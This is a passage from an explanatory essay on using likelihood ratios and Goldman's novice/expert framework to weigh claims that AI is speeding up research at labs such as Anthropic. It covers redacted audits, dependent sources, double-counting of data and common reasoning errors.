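But if the lab redacts most of the auditor's evidence, the listener might decide that the auditor would wrongly report a doubling 37.5% of the time. The ratio then falls to 2, the false reports rise from 54 to 135, and the listener ends up giving the doubling a 50% chance.

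The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and you multiply the first number by the ratio for each new piece of evidence.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The chief executive asserts it | 2 | 2 to 4 | 33% |
| An audit agrees, with its evidence public | 5 | 10 to 4 | 71% |
| The same audit, with most of its evidence redacted | 2 | 4 to 4 | 50% |

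The last two rows are alternatives, so the listener uses only one of them.

Redactions stop other people from finding mistakes, even though they don't change what the auditors saw. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the scores, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A reader needs good reasons to prefer the analysis that gives 1.9, and the strongest may be in the redacted parts of METR's assessment. Someone impressed by METR's earlier criticism of Anthropic might still choose a ratio of 3 instead of 2, which would give 60%.

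### Where the inputs come from

Nobody can look up these ratios, but a listener can check whether their own are consistent by asking how silence would have changed their belief. If chief executives make the claim 90% of the time when it is true, only 20 of the 200 labs with a doubled pace stay silent, compared with 440 of the other 800. Silence should therefore lower the listener's belief from 20% to about 4%. If silence wouldn't have lowered their belief, they don't really believe the 90% figure.

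The listener's starting probability matters at least as much. The chief executive and the redacted audit have a combined ratio of 4, which would move a listener who started at 5% to 17%, and one who started at 50% to 80%. Two people can therefore agree about how far to trust each source and still disagree about the claim. Arguing about why they started so far apart is more useful than arguing about whether the chief executive is honest.

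### The same speaker on other claims

A listener who trusts a chief executive on one subject shouldn't use the same ratio for the executive's claims on another. The table gives invented figures for three claims by the same person.

| Claim | Belief before | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes most of the lab's code | 80% | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 97% |
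| AI has doubled the pace at the lab | 20% | 90% | 45% | 2 | 33% |
| A takeoff has begun | 5% | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 6% |

The claim about code gets the highest ratio because the company can count the code and hundreds of employees would notice if the claim were false. The Decoder quotes an Anthropic employee who hadn't written any code for about five months. One remark is weak evidence, but if people still wrote most of the code, we would expect to hear many remarks to the contrary.

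A chief executive has much less evidence about whether a takeoff is happening. One doubling of the pace of research looks the same from inside the company whether or not the pace will keep rising, so even an honest executive would claim a takeoff almost as often if the claim were false.

The audit's ratio of 5 doesn't carry over either, because finding that the pace has doubled isn't the same as finding a takeoff. If auditors would report a doubling 80% of the time in a takeoff and 40% of the time otherwise, their report would raise the listener's belief in a takeoff from 6% to about 11%, which is still unlikely.

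### What a layperson can go on

All this assumes that someone without technical training can judge experts at all. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He discussed five sources of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
- whether other experts agree
- how other experts rate them, including their formal credentials
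- their interests and biases
- their track records

Experts' arguments are often the hardest evidence to use, because many of their statements are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. Still, if a novice sees one expert answer every objection in a debate while the rival never manages to, this is some sign that the first expert knows more. Goldman warns that quick and polished answers are a poor guide, since people can learn to sound well informed.

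Redactions make this harder because other experts, like novices, can't check the evidence that was removed. A professor of machine learning can judge whether METR's reasoning is sensible but doesn't know how fast Anthropic's research compute grew. Shlegeris may have been right to answer Ord's objection about Mythos by pointing to the redacted evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether that evidence resolves the objection.

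Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about whom to trust. In his example, ordinary people can't predict a solar eclipse, but on the day anyone can see whether the astronomer was right. Some claims about AI also become checkable later. Almost nobody outside Anthropic could check the scores of its unreleased models in October 2026, but anyone will be able to test those models if the company releases them. Claims about why the models improved may never become so easy to check, so a speaker who has reported scores accurately may still not have earned much trust when explaining the improvement.

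*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* objects to this whole approach. It accepts that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, but argues that judging the experts' reliability won't dependably give them a better justified belief either. The objection is serious for claims about a takeoff, where weighing testimony honestly moves an estimate only from 5% to 6%. It is less serious for claims about code, because outsiders know that a false count would be easy to expose. People who have to vote on a law or buy shares must still act on some estimate, and the objection gives them a reason to keep the likelihood ratios close to 1 unless they can say why a speaker would behave differently if the claim were false.

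### When many voices count as few

In autumn 2026, many people were saying that AI research was close to being automated. Their agreement should count for more if each of them could have been wrong without the others being wrong too.

Goldman uses the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong. The general rule for two speakers, X and Y, is:

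combined ratio = (X's ratio) × (how often Y agrees when X is right ÷ how often Y agrees when X is wrong)

A blind follower agrees 100% of the time whether X is right or wrong, so the second factor is 1. It is also 1 for someone who agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. That can happen if Y has separate data, or if Y listens to X's reasons and would have noticed a mistake in them.

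Suppose ten employees of one lab say that AI has doubled its pace, and each statement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they had all found this out separately, the combined ratio would be 1,024, which would raise a listener's probability from 20% to 99.6%. The ratio would still be 2 if all ten were repeating the same chart from a company meeting, and the listener's probability should then rise only to 33%. Most real groups are somewhere between these two cases.

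*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter on automated AI development, deserves more weight than one person's claim because its signatories work at competing labs, each with its own models and records. The number of labs therefore matters more than the number of signatures. Even the labs aren't fully independent, since their staff change employers, read the same papers and socialize with each other. Goldman also points out that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and such a bias would affect every lab. The letter also records only agreement, so it would be more informative to know what share of each lab's staff had declined to sign, and why.

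A paper with several authors is closer to one source of evidence than to several independent ones. Cunningham and colleagues could check each other's algebra, which makes mistakes in it less likely. But their estimate of how strongly AI progress feeds back into research used engineers' own reports of uplift. If those reports were too high, the estimate would be too high as well, regardless of how many economists wrote the paper.

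Surveying more people also doesn't remove a bias they share. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Around March 2025, developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with AI while believing that it saved them time. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it doesn't show that the survey's 1.3 estimate is wrong. But if the survey's respondents had the same bias as the developers, asking ten times as many people would have narrowed the confidence interval without correcting the error.

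Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees with Goldman that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but thinks that opinions which depend on each other can still add evidence. He argues that Goldman's formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add evidence by choosing carefully whom to follow. When Kokotajlo chose a slower trend for his forecast, he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt. He presumably thought they had good judgment, which is a small reason for others to think so too.

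This fits the rule above, because someone who chooses leaders well is more likely to agree with a leader who is right. Coady's objection is a good reason not to set every follower's weight at zero. It gives little reason to add weight for the ten employees with the same chart, because they didn't choose it over any other.

### Counting the same data twice

Dependence is harder to notice when one figure is calculated from another. Kwa derived his estimate of uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If the code figure has already made someone more confident that AI research is being automated, they shouldn't treat his estimate as a second observation.

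Suppose the code figure has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for the claim that AI has doubled the lab's pace. It would move a listener from 33% to 43%. If they applied the same 1.5 again after reading Kwa, they would reach 53% and think the claim more likely true than false, without having learned any new fact about Anthropic. Kwa does add an argument about what the figure implies. A listener persuaded by that argument could raise the ratio to, say, 1.7, but should still apply the ratio only once.

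News coverage can also make one source look like several. KSL and ETV Bharat published largely the same text about METR's assessment, so reading both provides no more evidence than reading one.

An audit that uses a lab's data partly repeats what the lab's leaders have said. A chief executive who announces a doubling has probably seen the same internal scores as the auditors, so if those scores exaggerate progress, they will mislead everyone who relies on them. The auditors can still catch other mistakes, such as a leader quoting the most flattering chart or overlooking a rise in training compute. The audit therefore deserves a ratio above 1, but a lower one than if the auditors had measured everything themselves. This would be true even if nothing were redacted.

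Forecasts based on different measurements from one company are only partly independent. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures for how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Todd said this lined up with other methods. The agreement gives the forecast some support, because a mistake by the AI that graded the tasks behind Anthropic's figures wouldn't affect the benchmark scores that other forecasters use. But if 2026 was an unusually good year for Anthropic, extending any of its trends would give dates that are too early.

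The practical remedy is to trace every report back to its original data before choosing any ratios. The listener then chooses a single ratio for each group of reports that share the same data.

### Common errors

A lab's financial interest in its claims is a reason to give them less weight, because it makes false claims more common, but not a reason to believe the opposite. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those funded by drug companies did. Companies may have funded research on more promising drugs, so bias needn't explain the whole gap. Even if it did, and a company's praise for its own drug were worthless as evidence, that would give readers no reason to think the drug fails.

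Similarly, if a lab would be equally likely to make a boast whether it was true or false (a ratio of 1), the boast should leave a belief of 20% at 20%. It should lower that belief only if the lab would be more likely to make it when it was false. The profit motive also doesn't always lead labs to exaggerate, as Anthropic's cautious public wording in August showed.

The table lists this error with others that are easy to make when weighing testimony.

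| Error | Sign that someone is making it |
|---|---|
| Dismissing a claim only because the speaker profits | They never ask how often the speaker would say it if it were false, or they believe the claim less after hearing it |
| Forgetting the starting point | They go straight from "an honest expert would say this" to "so it is probably true" |
| Counting heads | They give the number of signatories or experts but not how those people know |
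| Counting data twice | They cite several "independent" analyses that all lead back to one company's figures |
| Moving trust from one claim to another | Their evidence is about code, but their conclusion is about a takeoff |
| Accepting "consistent with" as support | They can't name a result that would have been inconsistent with the claim |
| Filling in the redactions | They assume that the hidden evidence supports what they already believed |
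| Using one doubt twice | They give the same reason for starting with a low probability and for distrusting the witness |
| Trusting the arithmetic too much | They report 71% without trying other reasonable inputs |
| Treating "unproven" as "false" | They put a claim at 0% because the evidence for it is weak |
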